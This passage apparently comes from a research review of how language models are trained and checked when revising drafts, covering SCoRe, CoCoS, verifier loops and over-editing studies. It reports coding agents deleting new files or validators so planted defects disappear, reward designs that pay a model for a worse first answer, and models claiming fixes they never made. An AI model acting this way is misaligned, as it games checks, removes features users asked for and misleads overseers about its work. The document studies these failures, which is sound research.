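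Later work has added the missing checks. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), a judge model compares each revision with the draft twice, with their order swapped the second time. An unchanged revision should at best tie, though a judge biased toward polished prose could still prefer a cosmetic edit. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. An unchanged revision can therefore pass the correctness check only if the draft was already correct.

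### Why unchanged revisions teach copying

What a model learns from an unchanged revision depends on what the training input contains. Scheurer and colleagues trained their model to write the selected summary from the post, without the draft or the feedback. An unchanged summary in that data would teach the model to write the same kind of first draft as before, which wastes an example but does not teach the model to copy a draft.

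The situation is different when the input contains the draft. Fine-tuning minimises a loss, the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of the example output, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. If the example output is identical to the draft, the model can bring its loss close to zero by copying, without understanding the problem or the critique. The attention heads described earlier make copying easy.

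Suppose 60% of the training examples keep the draft unchanged, 40% repair it, and the model cannot tell from the input which is which. Where a repair first differs from the draft, the model minimises its loss by giving the draft's next token a probability of 0.6. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so it copies the draft every time.

Genuine repairs are also mostly copied text. If adding the missing `WHERE` condition lengthens an answer from 600 to 626 characters, about 96% of the revised answer comes from the draft.

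A model has to learn to keep a good draft, so removing every unchanged revision from the data would be a mistake. The model needs a signal in the input that separates good drafts from bad ones, and a written critique can provide one. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, collected critiques and revisions of 1,000 responses. Annotators could write that a response needed no improvement. They had to act on every point in their critique and change nothing else, and a second annotator checked the result. Under these rules, a response stays unchanged only when the annotator found nothing to improve.

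The fine-tuned models followed critiques well. In 551 test cases, ChatGPT rated how closely revisions followed a detailed critique, on a scale of 1 to 5. The better model averaged 4.90, against 4.99 for ChatGPT's own revisions. It was much weaker at writing critiques, at 3.2 against 3.7. The paper doesn't measure how much text the revisions changed, and we can't learn much about rare failures from averages this close to the maximum.

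Jin and colleagues also computed the loss over the whole training record, including the initial responses, about three quarters of which came from weaker models. The model therefore learned to write flawed drafts as well as to repair them. *Reviser* (2026) avoids this problem in a model that writes by moving a cursor, inserting and deleting. When a training sequence contains a wrong token and its later correction, the researchers leave the wrong token out of the loss, so the model learns to delete it without learning to write it.

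The editing version of that model starts with the draft and outputs only the changes. Copied text adds nothing to the loss, so the training signal comes from the edits and is no longer dominated by long copied passages. To leave a draft unchanged, the model only has to choose the action STOP. It could still learn to stop too early, and its training data includes examples that need no change.

### Fine-tuning that produced no corrections

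The best-known evidence that training can suppress revision comes from Kumar and colleagues, who developed a method called SCoRe in 2024. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition mathematics problems and then revise its answers. They told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found, without revealing whether there was one.

The researchers first tried two forms of fine-tuning. STaR trains the model on its own conversations in which it turned a wrong answer into a right one, then repeats the process, here three times. Paired fine-tuning uses artificial conversations, built by placing a right answer after a wrong one to the same problem. The researchers also tried each method with added examples in which both answers were right, expecting these to keep the model from spoiling correct answers.

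| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with correct-to-correct examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Paired | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired, with correct-to-correct examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

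All percentages are shares of the 500 test problems. The model in the fifth row never changed a right answer to a wrong one, and it corrected none of its 225 wrong answers. Its second answers were still more accurate than those of the other three fine-tuned models, so a developer who compared only final accuracy would have picked the model that had stopped correcting itself.

In a correct-to-correct example, the second solution must also be right, but it need not copy the first word for word. Such examples still teach the model to repeat the final answer. The prompt doesn't include whether the draft is right, and repeating the answer every time is much easier than working that out.

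The extra examples are not the only cause, because models trained without them also tended to edit little. Kumar and colleagues measured the edit distance ratio between the two answers and found that the original model sometimes made large changes, whereas the fine-tuned models often made none. STaR still changed 19.6% of the answers from right to wrong, which is possible because a tiny edit can change a final answer.

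As training went on, the paired model also got worse at correcting its own current answers, though it got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers. Kumar and colleagues call this distribution shift, because the training examples come from the model before training, and by the end it makes different mistakes. Training on the model's current answers can solve that problem, but not the model's tendency to make few or no changes.

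### Why rewarding both answers is not enough

Kumar and colleagues next tried reinforcement learning because it uses the model's current answers. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct second answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose on both answers, but the gap between them did not grow. The model quickly learned to give the same answer twice, an example of *behaviour collapse*, in which a model learns to write a good first answer and then change little or nothing.

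The table below shows why, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers. The middle columns give the total reward when only the second answer counts and when both do. The last column gives the second answer's reward in SCoRe.

| First answer, then second | Only the second counts | Both count | Second answer's reward in SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 11 |
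| Right, then right | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | 1 | −10 |

If training rewards only the second answer, correcting a mistake and repeating a right answer earn the same reward. If it rewards both answers, repeating a right answer earns twice as much as correcting a mistake. The best policy is to answer correctly whenever possible and correct the remaining mistakes, but a large model can learn to solve most of its training problems at the first attempt, which leaves little to correct. When it then gets a new problem wrong, it hasn't learned to revise its answer.

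SCoRe counters this in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer and pays a penalty if its first answers drift from those of the original model:

objective = *r*₂ − *β*₂ × KL(current first answers, original first answers)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The weight *β*₂ was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. The penalty discourages improving the first answer, so the model has to increase its reward by making the second answer better than the first. This stage trains the model to revise before it can collapse.

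In the second stage, the model earns a reward for both answers, and the second also receives a bonus for improvement:

bonus = *α* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

With *α* = 10, as in the experiments, a model that corrects a wrong answer receives 1 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 11 for its second answer. If it repeats a right answer, it receives 1 + 10 × (1 − 1) = 1. If it spoils a right answer, it receives 0 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −10.

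SCoRe does not reward the model for failing on purpose, even though a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 in total and two right answers earn only 2. It credits each answer only with its own reward, so the first answer earns *r*₁ and no share of the later bonus. Getting the first answer wrong therefore loses the model a point and gains it nothing.

Once the model has written its first answer, a right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one, whether the first was right or wrong. Without the bonus, the difference is 1 point. Much of the bonus's effect may therefore come from giving the second answer more weight in training, rather than from treating corrections specially.

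Kumar and colleagues also tried adding 80% of the second answer's reward to the first's, with *α* = 1, but the model still collapsed. Under that rule, the first answer receives 1.8 when both answers are right and 1.6 when the model corrects a mistake, so repeating a right answer is still rewarded slightly more than correcting a wrong one.

### What SCoRe gained

After training with SCoRe, the model's accuracy rose from 60.0% on its first answer to 64.4% on its second. The paper's main claim is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, which compares this 4.4-point gain with the original model's 11.2-point loss. Most of the improvement came from leaving correct answers alone. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell by 14.4 points, while the share that went from wrong to right rose by 1.2. The trained model corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first answers.

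The results on code were more encouraging. After training, Gemini 1.0 Pro's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, rose from 52.4% on the first draft to 64.6% on the revision. Revising repaired its solutions to 15.2% of the problems and broke 3.0%, compared with 7.9% and 4.9% before training. Here most of the improvement came from new repairs.

The researchers removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On mathematics, the gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. Both parts seem to help, but each difference is only about ten problems out of 500, so the size of their contribution is uncertain. Training only on first answers produced the most accurate first answers, at 61.8%, but revision then lowered accuracy to 59.4%.

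*MM-ReCoder* (2026) uses a similar sequence for a model that writes code to reproduce a chart. It first trains the model on several revisions of the same draft, then on drafts and revisions together, with an optional bonus for improvement. Because the revisions in the first stage share a draft, any difference in their scores must come from the revision.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach models to correct themselves. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained ordinary models with a standard method and gave them 200 mathematics problems they had first answered wrongly. The training did not teach them to correct themselves in Korean, which the researchers attribute to the models' weak reasoning in that language.

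### CoCoS and very small models

Small models may revise so little before training that SCoRe fails. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* measured edit distance on coding problems where the second answer was wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B had barely edited its program (an edit distance ratio of 0.05 or less) in 93% of these cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Llama-3.2-1B had made no edit in 99%. These rates exclude cases where the second program passed its tests.

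When the researchers applied the first stage of SCoRe to these two small models, the penalty grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. They argue that because the second answer is nearly a copy of the first, any training that changes the second also changes the first and incurs the penalty. To test this, they trained a version of Qwen on pairs of programs, its own first and one by Gemini second, so that it learned to give two different answers. SCoRe's first stage then ran without collapsing. Llama collapsed even when they removed the penalty, so the penalty was not the only problem.

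Their own method, CoCoS, replaces the penalty with a different reward. Each program earns the share of its tests that it passes, from 0 to 1, instead of all or nothing. For two attempts, the total is

*R* = *γ* × *r*₁ + (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where *γ* is a discount factor. The researchers set it to 0.5, which gives *R* = *r*₂ − 0.5 × *r*₁.

| Tests passed by the first program | Tests passed by the second | Reward |
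|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.2 |
| 40% | 90% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0% | −0.5 |

In principle, this reward favors a poor first answer. For any given second program, each test that the first one passes lowers the total. Failing every test and then passing them all earns twice as much as passing them all both times. Even going from 40% of tests passed to 90%, which leaves the final program faulty, earns more than two perfect programs. Unlike SCoRe, CoCoS applies the total to both answers, so the model can increase its reward by writing a worse first program.

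The researchers report that with *γ* = 0, where the reward is *r*₂ − *r*₁, the model often learned to lower *r*₁. With *γ* = 1, where only the second answer counts, it failed to learn to correct itself. They chose 0.5 to balance the quality of the first answer against improvement in the second. But any value below 1 leaves a negative weight on *r*₁, which they don't discuss.

The copying habit probably explains why 0.5 works anyway. If the second program is identical to the first, the reward is *r*₂ − 0.5 × *r*₁ = 0.5 × *r*₁, so a better first program earns more. With *γ* = 0, an exact copy always earns zero, so the model gains nothing by improving its first answer. Under CoCoS, a better first answer raises the reward as long as the second answer improves by more than half as much. A model that had learned to rewrite its programs completely would lose this incentive to improve its first answer.

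A drawback is that an unchanged faulty program still earns some reward. The pair at 40% gets 0.2, although the model changed nothing in its second attempt.

The trained models show no sign of sabotage on MBPP, the set of short Python problems used for training and testing. The trained Qwen model got 45.0% of problems right on its first answer and 54.2% on its second. The original model, with three worked examples in its prompt, got 43.8% and 44.6%. The trained model's revisions turned a wrong answer into a right one on 11.0% of problems and a right answer into a wrong one on 1.8%. In one case, it had named a function `contains_duplicate` when the tests called `test_duplicate`, and its revision changed the name and kept the logic.

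Llama improved far more on first answers, from 27.6% to 57.2%, and reached only 59.4% after revision. It corrected its answers to 3.6% of all problems, about 8% of those it had got wrong. The paper does not report edit distances after training, so it's unclear whether Llama started to edit its programs or still mostly returned them unchanged.

### Learning to repeat from single answers

Many models learn mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning in which they answer each question once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, found that this training makes models more likely to repeat themselves. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B this way, then told it to try again after each wrong answer. On about 70% of the questions it failed five times, it gave the same answer every time.

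They also compared publicly available models before and after such training. After training, every model gave a smaller share of answers that differed from all its earlier ones.

| Model size | Training method | Distinct answers before | Distinct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| 1.5 billion | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 7 billion | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
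| 32 billion | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that this training concentrates a model's probability on a few answers. If *q*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*, two independent attempts give the same answer with probability

Σ *q*(*y*)² ≥ exp(−*H*)

where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The lower the entropy, the more repetition there must be. Suppose a model ignores its earlier attempts and gives one wrong answer with probability 0.5. It will give that answer five times running about 3% of the time. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the figure is 59%.

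This can't be the whole explanation, because it assumes that earlier attempts have no influence, and tests by Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest they have some. Training on single answers may also have contributed to the resubmitted code that Yen and colleagues found in DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2026, but their results can't show whether it did.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train over several turns, with "try again" after each wrong answer. A correct answer earns less the later it comes, and the model pays a penalty for repeating itself:

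penalty = *λ* × (1 − distinct answers / turns)

The penalty is 0.8*λ* for five identical answers and zero for five different ones. Training with this penalty improved success over several turns by up to 14% compared with single-answer training, without lowering accuracy on the first attempt. But "try again" appears in training only after a wrong answer, so the model never has to check whether its answer was right.

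*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested three ways of assigning rewards over several turns on school mathematics and reached a less favourable conclusion. Both results are plausible, because a bare "try again" gives the model almost no information. The training may stop the model from repeating its answer without supplying the knowledge it needs to answer correctly.

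### Training on critiques in 2026

More informative feedback gives a model more to learn from than the need to change its answer. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained models on conversations between a student and a teacher. The teacher can be the same model as the student, but it also sees the correct solution or the test results. After a wrong answer, the teacher writes a critique that is supposed to keep the solution hidden, and the student tries again. In tests, the teacher revealed the solution in only about 0.3% of cases. A correct answer ends the conversation and earns the student a reward of 1, while running out of turns earns 0.

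This design removes one source of behaviour collapse. A conversation ends at the first right answer, so the model can't earn a second reward by repeating it, and repeating a wrong answer earns nothing. But the critiques always address real mistakes, so the model gets no practice at rejecting an incorrect critique.

Gemma 3 12B, trained on mathematics problems, matched models with ordinary single-answer training on the first attempt, then outperformed them by more with each critique. It also improved at coding, which was not part of its training, while the single-answer version barely improved. After the same kind of training, Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard mathematics problems.

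Klissarov and colleagues also report that the untrained models tended to repeat their initial answers, while the trained ones adapted more to the conversation. This evidence is qualitative, and they don't give a rate of unchanged revisions before and after training. In one of their examples, a user asked a leading commercial model to "be concise" after a long explanation. The model said it would be concise but never shortened the explanation. Training on mathematics may not fix this kind of failure.

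Other recent methods make the edit itself part of the reward. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) trains models to repair damaged code with small changes. The reward combines test results, with a weight of 0.1, and edit distance, with a weight of 1.0. A repair that fails its tests receives −0.2 instead. If edit distance counted regardless of the tests, the model could do best by returning the faulty code unchanged, because that gives the smallest possible edit distance.

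For prose, *R2-Write* (2026) adds two scores to the usual judgment of the final text. The model receives +1 or −1 for whether its idea for a revision fits the grading criteria, and another +1 or −1 for whether the final text carries out that idea. The second score penalises a model that plans a fix but doesn't make it, which is close to a claimed fix. Unlike a test suite, this score requires a judgment about whether the text changed as planned.

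*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) handles claimed fixes more simply. Its revision prompt tells the model to write a fresh solution without mentioning the critique or the earlier attempt, and bans phrases such as "Correctly applying the critique". This keeps claimed fixes out of the answer, but a model could follow the instruction and still repeat the mistake.

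Two further methods target early errors that remain uncorrected in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) inserts artificial mistakes into the context during training and rewards the model for reaching the right answer despite them. Models trained this way were 43% to 60% better at recovering from a bad context than models trained with standard reinforcement learning. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) rewards the model for answering as well when a question arrives over several turns as it does when the full question arrives in a single message. Both methods train the model to depend less on what is already in the conversation. In an ordinary revision, however, the model must also keep the parts of the draft that are right, so a developer would need to check for lost content as well as corrected errors.

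## What gets a real fix, and what goes wrong when models are pushed to edit?

Training changes how readily a model edits. Developers who can't retrain a model can put it in a loop with a verifier that the model doesn't control. The verifier rejects a revision that still has the fault and returns the specific failure, such as the line that breaks a rule.

This loop checks only the output, so the model's claim to have fixed something doesn't affect the result. Which outputs pass depends on what the check covers.

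| Check | Unchanged revision | Cosmetic edit | Claimed fix | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the revision with the faulty draft | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it if the wording changed | Any rewording that keeps the fault |
| Test for the flagged fault | Catches it | Catches it | Catches a false claim about that fault | Removal of the faulty part, damage elsewhere |
| Compare the message with the changes | Only if the message claims a change | Only if the message claims a change | Catches a claimed change that is absent | A real edit that does not work |

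In the database example, a program could search the answer for a `DELETE` command without a condition. It would reject the repeated draft, the backup advice and the reply that falsely claims to have added the condition. But it would accept an answer with no command at all, or one with `DELETE FROM users WHERE 1 = 1`, whose condition is true for every row.

### A checker that knows the project's rules

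*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested such a loop on 30 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Five were correct, and the other 25 contained 31 planted defects. Many broke rules that aren't evident from the code, such as a ban on data-storage code importing from the web layer.

Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times in each set-up. In the first, the agent worked alone and was told to review the changes and fix any problems. In the second, the checker gave it the location of each violation and a repair goal, but no patch, and the agent could make a second pass if violations remained. The checker also reported when the agent had removed a file that the pull request added. In the third, Wynter turned that check off.

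The table shows the share of 125 runs in which every planted defect was gone, the code compiled and the feature survived.

| Model | Working alone | Checker, deletion check off | Full checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (smallest) | 26% | 54% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 70% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 (largest) | 45% | 85% | 93% |

Sonnet with the checker repaired twice as many runs as Fable alone, at $0.17 per change against $0.91.

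Most of the improvement came from knowing the rules. When the code alone revealed the defect, the three models working alone repaired it in 44 of 45 runs. When the defect broke an architectural rule, they repaired it in 37 of 135 runs alone and 121 of 135 with the checker (these counts ignore whether the code compiled). Critics who knew the grading criteria had a similar advantage in the study by Yen and colleagues. A general reviewer, GitHub Copilot in its default configuration, did not significantly change the repair rate for either of the two models Wynter tried it with.

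The checker, CodeAssure, is a commercial product of CodeAssure Labs. Wynter is affiliated with Singapore Management University and also with the company, and so has an interest in a good result. A Singapore Ministry of Education grant supported the research. Wynter wrote the defects and scoring rules before any run, kept the checker out of the scoring, and published the outcome of every run. Outsiders can recompute the statistics but can't easily check the scoring, because the agents' transcripts and code changes are available only under a confidentiality agreement.

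A bigger limitation is that Wynter configured the checker with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. It found all 31 defects, while nine free analysis tools without those rules found eight between them. A real project may have no written rules, and its checker would then find less.

An incomplete checker can make a model's repairs worse. One pull request made a function parameter required but left four calls without it, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, although it had repaired the whole defect in all five runs without the checker. The two larger models avoided the problem by giving the parameter a default value, which fixed every call. The company has since changed the checker to report all four.

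### Deleting the feature to satisfy the rule

Deleting a new file that contains a defect removes the defect, but the user also loses the feature. None of the three definitions of failure covers this case, because the text has changed, the defect is gone, and a message saying "fixed" is literally true.

This happened often. The next table counts the runs, out of 125, in which the planted defects were gone but the agent had deleted or emptied a file that the pull request added, or had undone a renaming that the pull request was meant to make.

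| Model | Working alone | Checker, deletion check off | Full checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Checking only whether the defects were gone would have given Fable alone an 80% success rate. Without the deletion check, the checker's other reports made Haiku delete more and barely changed Sonnet's behaviour.

Turning on the deletion check raised the share of complete repairs by 15 points for Haiku, 21 for Sonnet and 8 for Fable, though Fable's increase was not statistically significant. The check didn't leave noticeably more defects in place, so agents mostly rewrote the code they would otherwise have deleted. It also made each change 13% to 42% more expensive, partly because more runs needed a second pass.

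The deletion check looks only for missing or empty files, so it misses smaller removals. In two Python pull requests, a file that defines data formats broke a layering rule by importing code for a validator, a routine that rejects bad input. Some agents deleted the validator and kept the file. Deleting the validator accounts for eight of the 70 Python repairs that passed the full checker. Wynter suggests extending the check to functions and validators, but testing the program with bad input would be more direct.

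The agents had no compiler, and all 50 repairs that failed to compile across the study were in Rust or C++. It would be easy to add compiler errors to the feedback.

### How many attempts are worth making

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each additional repair adds. The team ran four published tools and a simple chat-style baseline on writing code, writing tests and translating code between programming languages. Three inexpensive models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini) could each make up to ten repairs after the first draft, using compiler errors or test failures as feedback.

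The table gives the average increase in completed tasks relative to the previous step. For example, if a repair raises the share of completed tasks from 40% to 50%, the increase is 25%.

| Tool and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Repair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-style baseline, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
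| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, and almost none came after the fifth to seventh. In five of the six set-ups, stopping after three repairs would lose very little. In the sixth, the chat-style baseline, multiplying the average increases together suggests that stopping after three would lose about a fifth of the tasks that ten repairs complete, and stopping after four about a tenth.

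The two OpenCodeInterpreter rows differ only in whether the first prompt contained the tests. An 871% increase is possible only from a very low starting point, so the first repair probably supplied requirements that the original prompt had left out. Developers can avoid that extra attempt by including the tests in the first prompt.

Some of the decline is unavoidable, because only the harder tasks remain for later attempts. Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat every run and caution that stronger models may need fewer attempts. Their cut-off is still a sensible default. *SAFEdit* (2026), a code-editing system, caps its loop at three rounds, citing earlier work in which further rounds sometimes made repairs worse.

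A loop should also stop early, or start afresh, if a revision matches any earlier version.

### Repairing code with no check at all

In the loops above, a correct program leaves the loop as soon as it passes. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studied loops with no outside check on whether the work is finished. It used 20 competitive programming problems and 40 human-written C++ solutions to each, some correct and some not. A model received one program with instructions to fix any bugs, and its output became the next input. The prompts never included test results, earlier versions or the problem the program was meant to solve.

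The two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each worked in two ways, rewriting the whole file or replacing one passage at a time to fix the most important bug. The researchers ran the hidden tests on every version and calculated the recovery and harm rates of a single turn. The figures below are for temperature 0. The recovery rates come from runs that began with an incorrect program, and the harm rates from runs that began with a correct one.

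| Model and way of editing | Incorrect programs repaired per turn | Correct programs broken per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one passage at a time | 2.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini, whole file | 10.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen, one passage at a time | 0.4% | 42.4% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.9% | 9.9% |

Over many turns, these rates matter more than the quality of the first draft. With a recovery rate *r* and a harm rate *h*, the proportion of correct programs settles at

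*r* / (*r* + *h*)

When Gemini started with correct programs and edited one passage at a time at temperature 0.7, it broke correct programs at a rate of 21.6% and fixed incorrect ones at a rate of 2.0%. If these rates stayed constant, only about 8% of the programs would end up correct.

At temperature 0, many runs ended in a cycle, with the model repeatedly making and reversing a change. In one two-step cycle, Gemini changed `q *= l - k + 1` to `q *= l - k`, then changed it back. Both times, its explanation supported the formula already in the code. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the user got working code would depend on when the revisions stopped. Cycles were more common when the model edited one passage at a time, perhaps because each small change left the rest of the program inconsistent with it.

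Other runs ended with an edit that changed nothing. Gemini once wrote that a `break` statement was in the wrong place, then replaced the passage with an identical copy.

The researchers then looked inside Qwen for whatever controls its readiness to edit. They asked it whether each program had a bug, with Y or N as the only possible replies, and kept the programs on which it was at least 90% sure. As in Tsui's experiment, they then took a difference between average activations, here at one layer of the model:

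*v* = mean activations (Y) − mean activations (N)

Adding *γv* to the model's layer 22 activations while it worked changed how readily it edited. At *γ* = −0.5, the model stopped editing completely, so every correct program stayed correct and no incorrect one improved. At *γ* = +0.5, the loop ran slightly longer, but the model also tried to replace passages that were not in the file.

Two tiny programs show the effect. One correctly prints "Hello, World!", and at *γ* = +0.7 Qwen wrote that the program used a deprecated namespace. The other prints "Hello, Word!", and at *γ* = −0.7 Qwen wrote that the spelling was right.

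The direction *v* comes from Qwen's own verdicts rather than the test results, so it reflects how strongly the model suspects a bug. Adjusting it doesn't help the model tell good code from bad. The harm rates are probably a poor guide to current agents, because both models are small and had to judge programs without knowing what they were for, which any reviewer would find hard. Wang-Lin and colleagues propose testing larger models and explicit goals next.

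### Too little editing and too much

Newer agents also edit correct code. On Wynter's five correct pull requests, with 25 runs per model, Haiku working alone made needless code edits in 64% of runs, Sonnet in 100% and Fable in 80%. Fable deleted the feature in its other five runs, so it never left a correct change alone. With the checker, which reported no violations on these pull requests, none of the models edited any code in 75 runs.

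That comparison makes the checker look somewhat better than it should, because the instructions also differed. The agents working alone had to look for problems, while those with the checker had only to fix the violations it reported, and it reported none. Wynter did not test both groups with the same instruction.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) varied the instruction. They gave agents 200 real bug reports, each with code in which the bug was already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing except perhaps tests or documentation. The agents changed other code in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

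In a second test, the researchers applied a weaker model's failed fix to the code in each of 150 tasks. The code still needed repair, but it looked as if someone had already dealt with the report. This test is closer than the first to revising a faulty draft.

| Instruction added to the bug report | Needless edits to fixed code, Sonnet 4.6 | Needless edits to fixed code, GPT-5.4 mini | Faulty code left alone, Sonnet 4.6 | Faulty code left alone, GPT-5.4 mini |
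|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 39.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Telling agents to edit increased needless edits. Allowing them to do nothing sharply reduced these edits but made the agents more likely to leave faulty code alone. This permission did no measurable harm on ordinary unfixed bugs, so a developer who tested it only on those bugs and on already fixed code would have seen only benefits.

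Whether the permission is worth giving depends on how often the code is already correct. Suppose a queue contains only fixed code and badly fixed code, and a needless edit is as bad as a missed one. For Sonnet, the permission prevents 15.5 needless edits per 100 fixed cases and adds 10.6 missed edits per 100 faulty cases. It therefore helps overall only if more than 10.6 / (15.5 + 10.6), or about 41%, of the cases are already fixed. Counting lost repairs instead of missed edits lowers the threshold to about 15%, because most edits to badly fixed code failed. Once a test has shown that a draft is faulty, the permission can only do harm, because the draft needs an edit.

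The trade-off is less strict in some settings. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, models repaired short Python functions with one or two planted bugs. The study measured excess edit as the normalised token distance beyond the smallest known repair. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of correct repairs by 2.3 points. Training for small edits also improved both measures. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only for correctness repaired 73.5% of the functions with an average excess of 0.189, while the same model trained for both correctness and small edits repaired 78.2% with an excess of 0.050. Every function had a bug, however, so neither result shows that a model would leave a correct function alone.

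Large changes aren't always excessive either. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, removed each block of code from successful repairs by 18 models and reran the tests. On a standard set of Python bugs, about 11% of the agents' code blocks were unnecessary by this measure, and about 14% of the human developers' were. A stricter check reversed the order, so the comparison is close.

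They also tried to remove the unnecessary code afterwards. Models that reviewed their own changes found 35.5% of it and broke 1.8% of the working repairs. Automatic removal, guided by the agent's and the project's tests, found 67.3% of it but broke about 11% of the working repairs. It was tested on a smaller set of repairs.

A remedy for unchanged revisions should therefore be tested on both faulty and correct drafts, with results reported separately. The evidence for two remedies described earlier, appending "Wait" and discarding repeated answers, comes only from wrong answers, so how much they damage correct ones is unknown. Some of the correct drafts should come with a mistaken critique, because users and reviewers make mistakes. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) has a useful measure of such damage, the irrecoverable damage rate. After following incorrect instructions over several passes,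 a model gets up to five attempts to repair the program unaided. The rate is the share of programs that never become better than the original buggy version.
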